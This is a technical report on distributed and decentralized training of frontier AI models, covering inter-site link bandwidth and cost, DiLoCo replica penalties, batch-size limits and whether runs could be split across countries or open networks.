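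Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 GPUs. In 100 days, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training used. Epoch AI imagines training a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

#### How fast the links must be

The sites would synchronize after every batch, so bigger batches would mean fewer exchanges. Beyond a certain size, though, bigger batches teach the model little more than smaller ones. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments that the largest useful batch is about 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

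Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, about 5% of the time spent computing. A signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the gradients takes much longer, because each link has to carry roughly one full gradient in each direction:

72 trillion values × 16 bits = 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second = 0.19 seconds

The exchange therefore fits into the quarter of a second if neighbouring sites are linked at 6 petabits per second. Training would take at most five days longer than on a single campus, and probably less, because the sites could start sending some gradients while still computing the rest.

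The batch size is the least certain number in this calculation, because no developer is known to have trained on close to 2,000 trillion tokens. If the largest useful batch were half as big, each step would take 2.4 seconds and the same exchange would add as much as 9% to the training time. The company could then buy faster links or overlap more of the exchange with computation.

#### What the links would cost

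Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the cable and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the servers another $150 billion.

The real cost would probably be several times higher, because Epoch AI's list leaves out transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. A link of 6 petabits per second has about 7,700 channels, with a transceiver at each end, so 23 links would need about 350,000 transceivers. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion. The whole network would still cost less than 2% as much as the data centres and servers.

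#### Why single sites come first

Epoch AI considers the design feasible but expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before trying anything like it. The developer Crusoe, for example, says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt data centre in Wyoming to be expandable to 10 gigawatts. Long links between sites add points of failure and complicate the software. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any algorithm that distant sites can, as well as future ones that might need too much communication to run across distant sites.

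Epoch AI expects companies to split a training run across sites mainly when it needs more than 10 gigawatts, with each site using from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. Using more than a thousand sites would require different methods, and Epoch AI sees little reason to do so because very small data centres have few advantages "except perhaps for concealing them".

### Tests over long distances

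#### Nvidia's 1,000-kilometre test

In 2025, Nvidia tested ordinary synchronization between data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. It ran training for a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre and then with half the GPUs in each. The divided system kept just over 96% of the original speed, with the GPUs achieving 49% of their theoretical maximum, compared with 51% at a single site.

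To reduce traffic between the cities, Nvidia first combined the gradients from the GPUs within each data centre, so the long link did not have to carry a separate gradient from every replica. The two data centres then exchanged their totals and distributed the result internally. The software also split each exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing, so that GPUs spent less time waiting for the link. A round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light needs to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre, so the cable must have taken an indirect route or the equipment along it added delay.

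Nvidia does not give the speed of the link, which is what another company would most need to know to repeat the test. A 16-bit gradient for this model is 680 GB, so the link was presumably very fast. Bandwidth probably explains most of the difference from Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiment, where data parallelism was more than ten times slower over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

The result comes from Nvidia, which sells both the chips and the networking equipment. The test used about 3% as many GPUs as Llama 4's training run. The test is good evidence that a distance of 1,000 kilometres need not slow training much, but a run with 100,000 GPUs would have more failures and more traffic to coordinate.

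#### WhiteFiber and DriveNets

In July 2026, the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had connected two GPU clusters 52 miles (84 kilometres) apart for WhiteFiber, which rents out computing power. The link carries 111.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s) with a guaranteed delay of 0.9 milliseconds. At that data rate, a gradient for Nvidia's test model would take about a twentieth of a second to send.

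DriveNets calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind and says the two clusters perform like one, but its announcement gives no figure for the loss of efficiency. The companies compared two racks of GPUs at the same site with two racks at different sites, which is a much easier test than training a large model on both clusters. The announcement is reasonable evidence that customers can now buy such a link, but little evidence of how well a full training run would perform on it.

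#### Meta's experiments with slow links

Li and colleagues built a test system at Meta with spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre between clusters. For most message sizes, communication time rose steadily with distance. The largest collective exchange they tried, 2 GB among 16 GPUs, needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometres. They also found that Meta's network lost more than 20 times as many data packets between regions as within a building.

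They then asked which kind of parallelism to use across a slow connection. They tested links so narrow that the GPUs could send 16 times as much as the link could carry. The best choice depended on the model:

- **Dense models**, which use all their parameters for every token, did better with data parallelism. For a model with 17 billion parameters, it was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism.
- **Mixture-of-experts models** did better with pipeline parallelism. For a model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts, it was 49% faster than data parallelism.

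This is because every expert adds parameters, and therefore gradients, even though each token uses only a few experts. The activations passed between pipeline stages stay the same size however many experts there are.

These experiments used at most 128 GPUs, but they still matter for very large runs because a developer of a large mixture-of-experts model might save bandwidth by putting different layers at different sites. No site would then need to hold a full replica.

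Cisco and Marvell are also developing equipment for links between regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, which covers a presentation at the Supercomputing 2026 conference. The article cautions that delays, congestion and lost packets can keep two well-connected clusters from working as one.

### Faster links or fewer exchanges

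Companies that can afford fast links have a good reason to buy them instead of using DiLoCo or a similar method, because ordinary synchronization leaves the training unchanged. Li and colleagues considered only "lossless" methods to avoid interfering with the work of Meta's model developers. With a lossless method, developers have one less possible cause to investigate if a model trains badly.

Cost also favours fast links in Epoch AI's design. The network, including transceivers, would cost about 1.6% as much as the data centres and servers. If a low-communication method needed 2% more computing to produce an equally good model, the extra computing would cost more than the network.

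The same 72-trillion-parameter run would need far less bandwidth if it synchronized every 100 steps and sent 4 bits per value. Each exchange would be a quarter of the size, and the sites could spread it over 480 seconds. The average rate would be 0.6 Tbit/s, a ten-thousandth of the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's design. Sending less data accounts for a factor of 400, and sending it continuously instead of in short bursts accounts for the remaining factor of 25.

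| Link | Capacity or average rate, Tbit/s |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design, between neighbouring sites | 6,000 |
| Microsoft's network between AI sites, as claimed in 2025 | Up to 400 |
| MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic | 200 |
| WhiteFiber and DriveNets | 111.2 |
| Epoch AI's run with low-communication training | 0.6 |
| Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo | 0.002–0.005 |

Nobody has tried a low-communication method on a model anywhere near 72 trillion parameters, and the model's quality might suffer. A company might still choose one to connect sites across an ocean, though on land it can lay more fibre instead. Epoch AI's design would need the full capacity of 30 undersea cables like MAREA, whereas the low-communication version would use about 0.3% of one.

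### Why frontier runs stay in one country

In these accounts, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft do not describe a frontier run that crossed a national border. The companies often leave out locations, so one could still have happened. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that its network could combine AI data centres "around the world", according to Lockwood, but he was describing the network, not a specific run. INTELLECT-1 used machines in several countries, but it was far from the frontier.

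The simplest explanation is that American companies haven't needed foreign sites. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design are all in the eastern United States, and they could support a training run a hundred times as large as Grok 4's. A company that can find enough power at home has little reason to comply with a second country's rules and rely on an undersea cable.

Security is probably another reason, because each new site holds another copy of the model that could be stolen, and a site abroad is also within reach of a foreign government. Renting sites from smaller companies could make this worse. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out GPUs, quotes a warning in its introduction from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that such providers "have limited cybersecurity". He was worried about AI agents taking over their machines, but weak security would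 also make it easier for people to steal a model.

Export rules limit which countries a developer can build in. The United States, for example, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so an American developer can't just build wherever electricity is cheap. Developers may also have less control abroad. Microsoft can reserve its whole Fairwater system for one job because it controls both the data centres and the dedicated fibre between them. In another country, it might have to share control with a local partner or share a cable with other users.

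None of these obstacles is physical, and how much they matter depends on the company. A developer with sites and trusted partners in several friendly countries might accept the added risk if it could not get enough electricity at home. A developer in a small country might have to look abroad much sooner.

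## What is lost as a run is divided among more sites?

A divided run produces a worse model from the same amount of computing, and the shortfall grows with the number of replicas that train apart. It is modest for models with a few billion parameters and up to eight replicas. Nobody has measured it for a thousand replicas, but rough extrapolations suggest that such a run would need two to four times as much computing as an undivided run to produce an equally good model.

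This applies to DiLoCo and similar methods. A company whose links are fast enough to synchronize at every step avoids the loss.

### Why separate replicas learn less

Data parallelism averages the gradients before the optimizer acts on them. In DiLoCo, each replica's optimizer acts on the gradients from its own share of the batch, and the resulting updates are averaged afterward. The order makes no difference with plain SGD and one inner step, but it matters with AdamW, because AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, and in a small batch that size is mostly noise.

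Suppose the true gradient for some parameter is 1, and the noise in a full batch is also about 1. The gradient's typical size is then √(1 + 1), or 1.4, so the useful part of the step is 1/1.4 = 0.71. If 64 replicas share the batch, the noise in each replica's gradient is eight times as large. The typical size rises to √(1 + 64), or 8.1, and the useful part shrinks to 0.12. Averaging the replicas removes most of the noise but doesn't restore the useful part. The developer can raise the learning rate to compensate, but for a parameter with a tenth of the noise, the useful part would shrink only from 1.0 to 0.78, so no single learning rate suits both parameters.

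Replicas can drift apart between exchanges, which can add to the loss. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes two replicas descending parallel valleys. The average of the two replicas may lie on the hill between the valleys.

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the damage from dividing a run appeared even without drift, which researchers have often blamed for most of it. They averaged the replicas after every step, which left no time for drift. A model with 178 million parameters and 64 replicas still ended with a loss of 3.157, compared with 2.880 for ordinary training. With 30 steps between exchanges, the loss was 3.208. These two tests used different outer optimizers, so they give only an approximate estimate of drift's share of the damage.

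*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) also compares synchronizing less often with using more replicas. With eight replicas of a model the same size, synchronizing every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised the loss by 2%. Increasing the number of replicas by the same factor, from eight to 64, raised it by 8%. A developer with slow links therefore loses less by communicating rarely than by dividing the run among many replicas.

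### The scaling laws for DiLoCo

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss depends on model size. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, by data parallelism and by DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps and split one total batch among them. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing, so the largest was trained on 48 billion tokens.

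The team tried many learning rates and batch sizes for every combination and kept the best result. It used the pattern in these results to choose settings for two larger models, one with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens and one with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. The table gives the change in loss relative to data parallelism.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
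|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
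| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not run |

Larger models lose less when a run is divided, but every model gets worse as replicas are added beyond two. DiLoCo with one replica beats data parallelism because the outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to average. A single site could also use one-replica DiLoCo, so dividing a run hurts performance slightly more than the table suggests. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas did 1.5% worse than one.

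#### The fitted laws

Charles and colleagues fitted a joint law for a model with N parameters and K replicas:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × K^(0.0116)

Doubling the size of the model lowers the loss by 6.6%, and doubling the number of replicas raises it by 0.8%. This law has the same replica penalty at every size, so it misses the narrowing gap in the table. Separate laws for each method do better on this point:

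data parallelism: loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

eight replicas: loss ≈ 21.051 × N^(−0.1018)

Under the scaling law for eight replicas, the loss starts higher than with data-parallel training but falls faster as models grow, and the two curves meet at about 10 billion parameters. The curve for four replicas meets the data-parallel curve at around 4 billion.

The two larger models test this prediction. At 10 billion parameters, the separate laws predict losses of 2.02 for data parallelism and 2.01 for four replicas. The actual losses were 2.090 and 2.096, so four replicas still had the higher loss. Charles and colleagues describe the predictions as good to within a few percentage points. That is respectable for predicting a loss, but not precise enough to rank the methods reliably, because they differ by only a few tenths of a percent.

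The gap for four replicas also stopped shrinking, at 0.26% for 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% for 4 billion and 0.29% for 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which doesn't match the losses it reports.) The two larger models used predicted settings instead of individually tuned ones, which may have hurt DiLoCo more. Kryś and colleagues take the study as a sign that low-communication training might keep pace as models grow. The results support this for two replicas, but they don't show that the penalty disappears for eight or more.

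#### Longer training and rarer exchanges

The pattern held when Charles and colleagues trained on 4 and 16 times as many tokens, with up to four replicas. They also found that infrequent exchanges harmed larger models less, at intervals of up to 300 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite at 1,000 steps, where a 160-million-parameter model was barely affected but models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters became noticeably worse. Both findings could be right if large models tolerate moderate intervals but not very long ones.

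The loss may also not reflect all of the damage. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes a small-scale test in which a model pretrained with DiLoCo did not recover its performance when the later phases used ordinary training. Google's larger tests of Decoupled DiLoCo found no such consistent harm after light post-training, so the problem may be specific to the small setup.

### What the penalty costs in computing

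A loss gap of 1% sounds trivial, but closing it takes about 23% more computing. By Charles and colleagues' law for data parallelism, the loss falls as N^(−0.0953). With 20 tokens per parameter, computing grows as N², so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by only about 10%. A gap can be converted into computing by raising it to the power of 2/0.0953, or 21:

extra computing ≈ (loss with replicas / data-parallel loss)²¹

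For eight replicas, this gives a factor of 2.2 at 35 million parameters and 1.25 at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI reads the same study as showing a 1.5-fold loss of computing from one replica to eight, which is between these figures. For four replicas at 10 billion parameters, the factor is 1.06.

Epoch AI then extends its figure to larger numbers. If every eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5, a run with K replicas needs

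1.5^(log₈ K)

times as much computing as an undivided one. The last column repeats the calculation with 1.25, the factor for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

| Replicas | Computing needed, at 1.5 per eightfold increase | At 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 100 | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| 1,000 | 3.8× | 2.1× |
| 10,000 | 6.0× | 2.7× |

Epoch AI acknowledges that these figures are naive, because they are extrapolated from results for one to eight replicas to a range a thousand times as wide.

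### Tests with up to 128 replicas

Horoi and colleagues have since partly checked this on small models, training a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas and a 512-million-parameter model with up to 64. They knew of no earlier study with more than about 20 replicas.

For plain DiLoCo, the extrapolation was far too optimistic. It assumes that every doubling of the number of replicas carries the same penalty, but going from one replica to two raised the smaller model's loss by 0.5%, and going from 64 to 128 raised it by 5%. With 64 replicas, the larger model reached a loss of 2.863, only slightly better than the 2.881 that the smaller model reached with ordinary training and about an eighth of the computing. Interpolating between the two ordinary runs shows that training with 64 replicas took about seven times as much computing as ordinary training would need to reach the same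 loss, whereas the formula gives 2.25 times.

Better optimizers recover much of what is lost when a run is divided among more sites. Belilovsky and colleagues compared several optimizers, using up to 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model and synchronizing them every 30 steps. The table gives the final losses.

| Inner optimizer | Ordinary training | 8 replicas | 64 replicas | 96 replicas |
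|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.881 | 2.958 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.738 | 2.787 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.649 | 2.676 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.646 | 2.663 |

With 96 replicas, the loss rose by 12% under AdamW but only 2% under SPlus. SOAP and SPlus recombine the parameters so that the noise in different directions is nearly independent, then even out the sizes of the updates. Belilovsky and colleagues argue that this keeps noise from building up in a few directions, where averaging removes too little of it. Horoi and colleagues tried a similar correction after averaging, called IsoLoCo, which reduced the penalty for 128 replicas of the smaller model from 16.5% to 9.7%.

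For a developer who can choose any optimizer, the relevant comparison is between the best divided run, SPlus with 96 replicas at 2.663, and the best ordinary run, SOAP at 2.563. SOAP's improvement between the two model sizes suggests that closing this gap would take about 2.4 times as much computing. The naive formula happens to give the same figure for 96 replicas.

The formula may well be too pessimistic for large models. The penalty shrank with model size in all three studies, and Google found no consistent gap on text with eight learners and up to 9 billion parameters. Rahman suggests that replicas of larger models follow more similar paths. But the penalty for each doubling rose in the small models, and the gap in Charles and colleagues' study stopped shrinking after 2.4 billion parameters.

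No published test appears to settle what is lost as a run is divided among more sites. The experiments with about 100 replicas used models with roughly half a billion parameters or fewer, and none reached 1,000 replicas. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized run, averaged about 17 contributions per round and had no conventionally trained counterpart for comparison.

### The largest useful batch

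Even with perfect communication, a developer cannot add sites indefinitely, because the sites must share a batch of limited size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the largest at which doubling the batch still nearly halves the number of training steps. Beyond that size, extra sites process more text without making training much faster.

A run with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. A formula by Zhang and colleagues, which Epoch AI quotes, puts the critical batch for D tokens at

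B = 17.75 × D^(0.47)

which is about 44 million tokens in this case. Ten sites would get 4.4 million tokens each per step, which is plenty. A thousand would get 44,000 each, or about 11 passages of 4,096 tokens, and would measure very noisy gradients.

The formula is uncertain at this scale. For the 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's 23-site design, it gives a batch of 280 million tokens, a quarter of the 1.1 billion that Epoch AI assumed. DiLoCo also favours larger batches as replicas are added. In Charles and colleagues' fit, the best total batch grows as K^(0.34) for K replicas, so it is twice as large with eight replicas as with one, and each of the eight processes a quarter of what a single replica would.

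### Errors from compression and delay

Compression probably causes a smaller loss than division. SparseLoCo, for example, almost matched data parallelism in its small-scale tests. Rahman, who simulates large divided runs, assumes that 150-fold compression wastes 1% of the computing. He bases this on Covenant-72B, which is weak support because nobody trained the same model without compression for comparison. Epoch AI also cautions that researchers haven't tested many of the techniques at scale or in combination. Still, compression errors that differ from site to site should partly cancel when averaged, so the loss from compression need not grow as sites are added.

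Hiding communication behind computation can do more damage. In Eager DiLoCo, a replica uses its own newest change as a stand-in for the latest average instead of waiting for it. That change makes up half of the average with two replicas but only a sixteenth with 16. *LACCO* (2026) reports tests on a 134-million-parameter model with 16 replicas, in which Eager DiLoCo ended with a loss of 3.445, compared with 3.143 for ordinary DiLoCo. The paper's own method, which keeps all replicas on the same shared updates, reached 3.154. Developers can therefore avoid most of this damage, but they can't assume that a method that works with two sites will also work with many.

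### Slow and missing sites

If each site has a 99% chance of finishing a round on time, all the sites will finish on time in 90% of rounds when there are ten of them, but in only about one round in 23,000 when there are a thousand. A large group therefore can't wait for every site and has to treat dropouts as normal, as Snewin says of Pluralis's system.

Decoupled DiLoCo's brief wait for stragglers already works well, at least with a few learners. The main loss is then the work that absent sites would have done and the time they need to catch up.

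A site that rejoins the run has to download the current model. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each is 4 terabytes, which takes nine hours to download at 1 gigabit per second. If each site dropped out once a week, it would spend about 5% of its time downloading. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, sending a copy to a new replica caused no downtime unless the transfer took more than six times as long as a training step. A nine-hour transfer far exceeds that limit, so a run over slow links would need another way to supply copies, such as a separate server.

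### Too little memory

A small site may not have enough memory for the model size that suits the run. With AdamW at 12 bytes per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model needs 24 terabytes, the memory of about 300 H100s. A site with 16 H100s can hold roughly 107 billion parameters. If a thousand such sites used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that size, they would process 780 trillion tokens, about 370 times as many as the usual 20 per parameter would require. A small model learns less and less from additional text, and developers might not find that much good text.

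Rahman's simulations include this effect. In one, 101 sites had room for a model with 160 billion parameters and trained it on 21 times the optimal amount of text. A developer free to choose a larger model could have matched its quality with 37% of the computing, after allowing for the replica penalty. Developers would accept some of the extra computing because a smaller model is cheaper to use.

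Sites can avoid the memory limit by dividing the model's layers among themselves, as Pluralis does. This also reduces the replica penalty, because if ten sites together hold one replica, a thousand sites hold only 100. However, compressing the activations sent between sites may reduce quality.

Rahman found that averaging the replicas was the largest source of inefficiency in most of his simulated runs. It left 15% to 90% of the computing effective, while long intervals between exchanges wasted 2% to 10%. These figures rely on Charles and colleagues' results, so they don't independently support those results.

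### The 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP estimate

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarises a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates that a three-month run can't use its chips efficiently above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even when they are all in one building.

Larger runs have less time for each step. A run with 100 times the computing trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. Epoch AI assumed that the useful batch grows only with the cube root of the model's size, or about 2.2 times, so the run needs 4.6 times as many steps in the same three months. The developer has to spread each step over many more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Smaller multiplications need more data per operation, and eventually the chips spend more time moving data than computing.

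Adding chips beyond this point is wasteful but still speeds up training. Latency sets a firmer limit, because the chips must exchange results several times in each layer. Epoch AI gives this condition:

N ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × latency)

With a three-month training run, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

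Batch size is the weakest assumption in the lower estimate. Efficiency drops at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, rather than 2 × 10²⁸, if the estimate uses the formula that Zhang and colleagues published a few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper. Epoch AI's later design for 23 sites also exceeds the original limit, with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning about batch sizes than as an upper limit on training.

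The largest run Epoch AI knew of at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 has since used ten times as much. If the compute used by the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027.

DiLoCo helps less with this limit than one might expect, because it reduces only the traffic between replicas. Each replica still has to take all its steps in sequence, with fast exchanges among its own chips. The number of steps falls only if the total batch grows, so the gain again depends on how large a batch can be and still be useful.

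### Ten sites and a thousand

For a run the size of Grok 4's, the limits rank roughly as follows, from most to least serious.

| Rank | 10 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replica penalty: perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times the computing | Replica penalty: perhaps 2 to 4 times, with no direct test |
| 2 | Slow or missing sites: a few percent with current methods | Memory: severe for sites with far fewer than 300 H100s |
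| 3 | Compression: probably around 1% | Batch size: only about 44,000 tokens per site |
| 4 | Batch size: no real constraint | Slow or missing sites: manageable if the run never waits for all |
| 5 | Memory: no constraint for large sites | Compression: probably small |

The order is least certain for a run split among a thousand sites. If each site had only 16 chips, memory could easily matter more than the replica penalty. The table omits the data-movement limit because that limit depends on the total size of the run, and runs are still some way from reaching it.

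The replica penalty depends on the number of replicas, not the number of sites. If fast links joined a thousand sites into 20 groups, and each group synchronized at every step, the run would have 20 replicas and need about 1.4 to 1.8 times the computing. Ten sites with fast enough links would have no replica penalty. Small sites on ordinary internet connections can't synchronize at every step, so they have the highest penalty. They are also the most likely to run out of memory.

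## Could a frontier run be spread over many countries so that none hosts a recognizable one?

A developer with enough chips could divide a run the size of Grok 4's among a hundred countries, and each country would host fewer chips than some start-ups use. No government would find anything on its territory that looked like a frontier run. The open networks that pool strangers' machines have come nowhere near doing this. A large company or a group of governments could do it, but would find it hard to keep secret, because it would have to obtain well over 100,000 chips, pay for them and manage the work.

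### How far open networks could grow

Epoch AI concluded in a December 2025 study that slow connections would not limit decentralized training any time soon, but that the networks doing it would struggle to gather enough chips.

For the connections, it started from INTELLECT-1, whose participants sent every value of the pseudo-gradient in 8 bits. Sending only a quarter of the values, in 4 bits each, would cut the traffic by a factor of eight, so the same links could serve a model eight times as large. With eight times as much text, training that model would take 64 times as much computing. Overlapping the exchange with computation would allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together, these existing methods could take INTELLECT-1's setup to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3% of what Grok 4 used.

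Covenant-72B supports the view that the shortage is of participants rather than bandwidth. Its network links were fast enough to train a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, but fewer participants joined than the organisers had planned for.

#### The growth trend

By Epoch AI's count, the computing used in decentralized runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The computing used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI does not expect it to catch up before 2030.

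The trend is a poor basis for a forecast. It implies a starting point of about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 20 minutes, and a run that small is much easier to scale up than one that already uses a whole data centre. The two lines would also meet at about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 7,000 times the computing used to train Grok 4. For decentralized training to catch up this way, strangers would have to pool far more computing than any company has today.

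The runs of 2026 have fallen behind the trend of 20-fold growth a year. Consilience had used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and growth at that rate from December 2025 would have raised the record to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ by early October 2026. The actual record, Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³, is a sixth of that. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B's results in March 2026, the record grew eightfold, or a little under fivefold a year. If growth continued at this slower rate, decentralized training would keep pace with the frontier but never catch up.

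A record like this depends on a few runs, so one well-funded project could restore the trend. Recent announcements do not suggest that one is coming. According to a press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a team called Chutes presented a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model at a Bittensor conference in Montreal in September 2026 and said the run had cost $6,500. Another team announced a data centre costing $4 million. These are useful steps for small developers, but a frontier run costs hundreds of times as much.

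#### Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's chips

Epoch AI also compared decentralized training with three larger pools of computing. The last figure in the table assumes the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Pool | Size | Training possible in about 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| AI data centres worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | $30 billion, about 1 gigawatt | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
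| All AI chips in late 2025 | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Volunteers lend their computers to Folding@home to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak, the project had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and Kryś and colleagues calculate that the GPUs did 94% of the work. Taken at face value, the whole project matched only about 6,000 H100s, which could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because training is a very different kind of work. The volunteers' computers could also simulate proteins without constantly exchanging results.

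The Bitcoin comparison is about money, since machines built to mine Bitcoin cannot train a model. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the whole network at about $30 billion, based on what one mining company spent to add capacity. At that company's energy efficiency, the network would draw about 14 gigawatts. Scattered owners have therefore built a system that uses more electricity than any AI data centre. AI equipment costs much more per watt, so $30 billion would pay for only about one gigawatt of it.

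Bitcoin miners invest in computing because the network automatically pays them for work that anyone can check with almost no computation. AI training is less attractive to these investors because software such as Gauntlet can only estimate whether a contribution helped, and the work has little value unless the run produces a model people want. Bitcoin shows that strangers can finance computing on this scale, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for AI training.

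The stock of AI chips is the most generous comparison. Less than 1% of it would have been enough to train Grok 4 in 100 days, and the stock has grown quickly since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Many chips belong to companies other than the leading AI labs, although Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Nobody knows how many chips sit idle for months at a time. Owners can rent out idle chips, so a network would usually have to pay the market price for them.

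Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as they do today, and that fast growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because a run growing 20-fold a year would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Even if open networks attracted as much money as Bitcoin, they would run out of additional computing about halfway to catching up with frontier runs.

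### Who could pay

Renting the chips for the contributions accepted into Covenant-72B's training would have cost about $1.6 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.7 billion, not counting any efficiency lost by dividing it. Large customers would get better prices but would still pay at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

#### Volunteers

Volunteers could avoid most of this bill by using hardware they already own. But finishing in 100 days would take about 6,400 times the speed of Pluralis-8B. Pluralis had roughly 100 machines, including its own, so the same mix would require about 640,000 running at once, more than twice the number of GPUs in Folding@home at its peak. That peak came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when volunteers could help study the virus. A training run would need to attract more people than that and keep them for months.

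#### Token networks and investors

A token network can pay participants without raising money first, but its payments are worth only as much as the token. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German report on TAO's fall after Covenant AI left, attributes much of the token's value to the hope that Bittensor will play a special role in decentralized AI. This makes the funding fragile, because a failed run or a public quarrel lowers the price, participants earn less, and some of them move their chips elsewhere.

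Start-ups can also raise money from investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent companies in the field had raised $145 million between them, including $50 million by Nous Research, $43 million by Gensyn AI, $20 million by Prime Intellect and $7.6 million by Pluralis. That is less than a tenth of $1.7 billion, and it also has to cover salaries. The companies' stated goal was to match o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, by the end of that year. Covenant-72B was finished later and performed about as well as models from 2023 and 2024.

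If training were cheaper, these sums would pay for more of it. 0G Labs says, citing Forbes, that its approach costs about 95% less than centralized training. The company doesn't show how that figure was calculated, and low-communication methods do not reduce the amount of computing, so the saving would have to come from much cheaper chips, electricity or networking. If the saving were real and easy to repeat, large companies would have good reason to copy the approach.

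#### Public computing and donors

Governments already own supercomputers with thousands of AI chips, and several could in principle pool them. These machines serve many research groups at once, and their operators often limit a job to one to three days, after which it returns to the queue. A training method that lets replicas join and leave a run would suit these limits, but the governments would have to turn other scientists away for months.

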